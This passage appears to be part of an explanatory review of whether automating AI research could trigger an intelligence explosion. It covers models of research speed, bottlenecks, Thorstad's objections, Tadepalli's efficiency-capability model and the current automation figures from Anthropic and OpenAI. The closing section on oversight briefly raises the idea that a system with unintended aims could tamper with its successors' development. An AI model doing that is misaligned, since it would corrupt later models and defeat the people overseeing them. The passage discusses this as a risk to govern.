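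Anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would be crippled but AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain the difference, because it would be quite a coincidence if extra speed stopped being useful at exactly the speed of human thought. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people but have the same computers. The aliens might also doubt that faster researchers would help much, and they would be wrong if NormalCorp really does far outperform SlowCorp.

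Greenblatt and Lifland discuss several reasons why the two steps might differ. Large teams waste more effort than small ones, so the step up increases the workforce 50-fold while the step down cuts it only fivefold. They treat these changes as roughly equal in effect, about a factor of three each. A week is also a short time for people, who need a while to get started on a task. Losing its few best researchers may also hurt a company more than having thousands of equally good ones would help it.

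Another objection is that companies already balance their spending between staff and computers, so speeding up only the researchers may add little. Similarly, a farmer with a hundredth of the usual water will grow much less wheat, but a hundred times as much water on the same land will hardly help. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this matters much, because AI research kept progressing while its computing power grew more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years. That is a fair reply, but it concerns growth in computing power, and nobody has yet seen what happens when researchers become 50 times faster and their computers stay the same.

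The thought experiment gives people who expect a small effect something to explain, but it isn't evidence for the factor of 20. It also changes the size, speed and skill of the workforce all at once. If the larger workforce accounts for a factor of about three, and the effects multiply, greater speed and skill together account for a factor of six or seven.

The assumed 50-fold speed advantage is also high. Working around the clock accounts for a factor of three, which leaves a factor of about 17. Chan and colleagues' workforce estimate implies that, at today's speeds, a copy does the work of about five researchers, even with the longer hours. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that the first automated researchers may be fewer and slower, but they expect costs to fall quickly afterwards.

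### Why more copies may not help

A factory that doubles its workers, land and machines can make at least twice as many robots by doing the same thing twice. Research is different, because two teams that make the same discovery add no more than one team would. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) starts from this difference. Extra researchers help only to the extent that research is parallelizable, meaning that they can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

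The standard model allows for some duplication through λ, but it sets no upper limit on how fast progress can be with enough researchers. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find an improvement, install it, test it and probably repeat the process several times.

Trammell therefore proposes that there is a ceiling on how many researchers can usefully work at once, and that better technology can raise it. An accurate simulator of the factory would let engineers test many changes at the same time, for example, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents lets more of them work on one project. What happens after AI takes over AI research then depends on how quickly the ceiling rises:

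- If it rises at least as fast as the AI research workforce, the standard model's prediction is unchanged.
- If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology that the researchers are improving, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, progress may become faster without continuing to accelerate.

Nobody knows which case applies to AI. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed period, to see when the extra agents start repeating one another's work.

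Copies of an AI system should be easier to coordinate than people, since they start with the same knowledge and can share all their records. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling a great deal when machines take over research, but only once. Copies also tend to share biases. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

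### What faster thinking can and cannot avoid

Higher serial speed avoids some of these limits. Suppose a research project takes 50 rounds. In each round, a researcher spends four days studying the last result and designing the next experiment, which then runs for one day. The project takes 250 days.

A thousand copies of the researcher might design better experiments and need fewer rounds. But if they still need four days to think, each round still takes five days, because they can't study a result until the experiment produces it. A single researcher who thinks 50 times as fast needs only about two hours of thinking per round and finishes the project in 54 days. It also spends no time coordinating with colleagues or duplicating their work.

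But the experiments still take 50 days, so even a researcher who could think instantly would save only four more days. The project can't go more than five times as fast unless someone shortens the experiments, for instance by building faster chips.

The fast researcher also needs more computing power per day, since it runs the same 50 experiments in about a fifth of the time. If the company has no spare computers, the experiments have to wait. Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied whether limited computing power would prevent an intelligence explosion. According to Chan and colleagues' summary of the evidence, the answer depends on whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. If they must, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion. More efficient algorithms would not solve the problem by themselves, because they reduce the computing power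 needed for experiments and for full-scale training by the same proportion.

Computing power is less of an obstacle if small experiments can show what will work in large models. Researchers already make some predictions this way, but Chan and colleagues warn that small tests may be a poor guide to the largest models. Faster thinking could help by giving researchers more time to choose experiments carefully and find bugs before running anything.

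Data may be another limit. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even today's rate of progress after 2028, and faster AI researchers can't make people write more of it. In mathematics and programming, models now learn partly from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers quickly. This is harder in biology, where checking an answer may require a slow laboratory experiment.

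### Months of training

Training a leading model can take three months or more. Suppose a company spends nine months on research and then three months training its next model. If its researchers become ten times as fast, the cycle shrinks from 12 months to 3.9, so progress is about three times as fast. As long as training takes three months, progress can't be more than four times as fast, however fast the researchers become.

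Ord calls the length of such a cycle the generation time and argues that people have paid too little attention to it. Solomonoff's series reaches infinity in four years only because every cycle takes half as long as the last. If the cycles instead took 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on (two years divided by the cycle's number), they would still shrink towards zero, but their total length would grow without limit. The first ten would take 5.9 years, and the first hundred 10.4.

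Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time a cycle can take, which would make infinite progress in a finite time impossible. Change could still be rapid, however. If every cycle took three months and doubled a system's ability, its ability would grow 16-fold a year. Ord suggests a period of acceleration while AI shortens the cycles, then steady but very fast exponential growth, and finally a levelling off.

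Companies can also reduce the delay by making training more efficient, or by continuing to improve an existing model after its initial training, which avoids a full new training run each time. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halves about every six months. On the same computers, a three-month training run would take six weeks if it started six months later.

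However, a company can use the saving to train an equally good model in half the time or a better model in the full three months, but not both. Forethought notes that companies have used efficiency gains both to cut costs and to build more capable models. A company in a race may well prefer the better model, in which case its training runs would not get shorter.

### A philosopher's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) doubts that AI could improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is far more intelligent than people. Thorstad calls this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence, and raises four other objections.

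Good ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but the productivity of the research behind it fell 18-fold. Companies made up the difference by spending far more on research. The growth model already allows for this through β, so the objection is that r will be lower than Chan and colleagues assume, at least after many rounds of improvement. They agree that r must eventually fall below 1 but don't know when.

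A single bottleneck can also hold back a whole process. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instant and the rest takes as long as before, the process is only ten times as fast. This is probably Thorstad's strongest objection, and it applies to AI research because researchers have to wait for experiments and training runs.

Thorstad also cites physical limits, such as the energy that chips need and the size of atoms. These limits matter less, at least at first, to an intelligence explosion that comes from software alone.

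The last objection is that intelligence seems to grow more slowly than computing power. For example, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in chess ratings. But this depends on how one measures progress. Chess ratings are logarithmic, as Ord notes, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of winning.

Thorstad also criticises Chalmers's argument for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers argued that small differences in design ability can have large effects, giving the example that Turing helped to design the computer while an average person designed nothing comparable. Thorstad replies that one example from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, cannot show that such differences continue to have large effects. Many people may also have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer.

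These objections are more convincing against an explosion that continues far beyond human intelligence than against a shorter one. The nine doublings in Chan and colleagues' calculation would take about three and a half years at today's pace. For them to happen in 17 months, r has to stay above 1 for that long, which is a much weaker claim than the one Thorstad rejects. Progress at that speed would still be a very large change for the people who had to adapt to it.

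### Efficiency and capability

The standard model assumes that enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, considers this implausible because no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates progress in capability from progress in efficiency. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much useful work AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

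This is close to the difference between ability and the advantages of system B. In Tadepalli's model, doing the same task better or more cheaply counts as efficiency. The match isn't perfect, because Tadepalli estimates capability from time horizons, which also depend on how often a system makes mistakes. Serial speed counts only if it gets more work out of the same computers. A company that runs one copy faster by running fewer copies may gain nothing in the model.

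Efficiency and capability must both improve fast enough for an explosion. If only efficiency improves, AI needs less computing power for the tasks it already does, but people still have to do the rest, and their speed eventually limits progress. Improving capability alone lets AI take on more tasks, but the same computers have to do all of them, which cannot keep progress accelerating as ideas get harder to find.

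Tadepalli calculates a separate version of r for each. For efficiency, it is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of the research workforce:

0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

These continuous growth rates mean that AI became about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the research workforce at leading companies grew to about 2.4 times its size. The ratio of the two growth rates is therefore only just above the threshold of 1.

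The figure for capability is 3.45. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. If people still had to do half the work, two doublings would reduce their share to 8%.

To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the inputs. In 49% of them, both figures were above 1, which means an explosion. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. Tadepalli warns against treating 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor. The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency is improving, and estimates of that differ by a factor of ten. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

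The model also leaves out the need for computing power to run experiments, a need that could make an explosion less likely. But it never reaches full automation, and it treats an AI with better judgement than any human researcher as merely more efficient. These last two simplifications could make an explosion look less likely than it is.

### How much of the research AI does now

Anthropic estimates that its systems did 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from about 1% early in the year. According to Tadepalli, the company divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by staff time, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

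If the automated 26% took no time and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. With 90% automated, it would be ten times as fast, and with 99%, a hundred times. Most of the acceleration therefore comes from automating the last few tasks, which may well be the hardest.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) instead measures how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help. It estimates that in October they completed 46% of the tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These are success rates on tasks that staff chose to delegate, so they don't show what share of the company's research is done by AI.

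Chan and colleagues conclude that the productivity gains are not yet large enough for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. They report that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Extrapolating from recent trends, they tentatively suggest that by mid-2028 AI could complete research projects that take a person months.

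### Overseeing faster research

AutomatedCorp illustrates how hard such research would be to oversee. Its 200,000 copies, each working 50 times as fast as a person, would do as much work as 10 million researchers. If NormalCorp's 4,000 employees supervised them, each employee would be responsible for the work of 2,500 researchers. In an eight-hour day, the employee would have about 12 seconds to check each researcher's work for that day.

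Sampling and AI reviewers would help, as they do with other kinds of work. But Chan and colleagues warn that people who stop doing the research may lose the expertise they need to judge it. A system with unintended aims could also tamper with the development of its successors. Unlike an error in a fraud filter, which affects the cases the filter handles, a fault in an AI researcher could affect every later model.

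Outside the company, the main difficulty would be having too little time to respond. If progress were ten times as fast as today, AI would advance as much during a three-month safety study of a new model as it now does in 30 months. The findings might hardly apply to the models in use by then. Ord adds that larger jumps between models would give society less chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful ones. A company with a two-month lead would also be 20 months ahead at today's pace, which would make it harder for rivals or governments to restrain it.

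AI could also speed up safety research. Some of that research is ordinary programming and experiments, which should benefit as much as any other AI research. Deciding how much risk to accept, or getting several governments to agree on a rule, would probably not become ten times as fast.

Chan and colleagues want governments to require AI companies to report how much of their research is automated, and to consider placing independent auditors inside some of them. Ord proposes that companies also report their generation times. Tadepalli suggests that a government wanting to prevent an explosion could limit efficiency gains. On the central estimate of the returns on efficiency, reducing them by about 6% would be enough. But the estimate ranges from 0.45 to 2.52, so the reduction needed could be anywhere from zero to more than half.

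Chan and colleagues also propose limiting how much more capable a company's systems can become in a given period. This is similar to a rate limit on an agent's actions, and it would give people time to study each system before the next one. It would require a reliable measure of capability, but METR's existing tasks are too short to measure the best models well.
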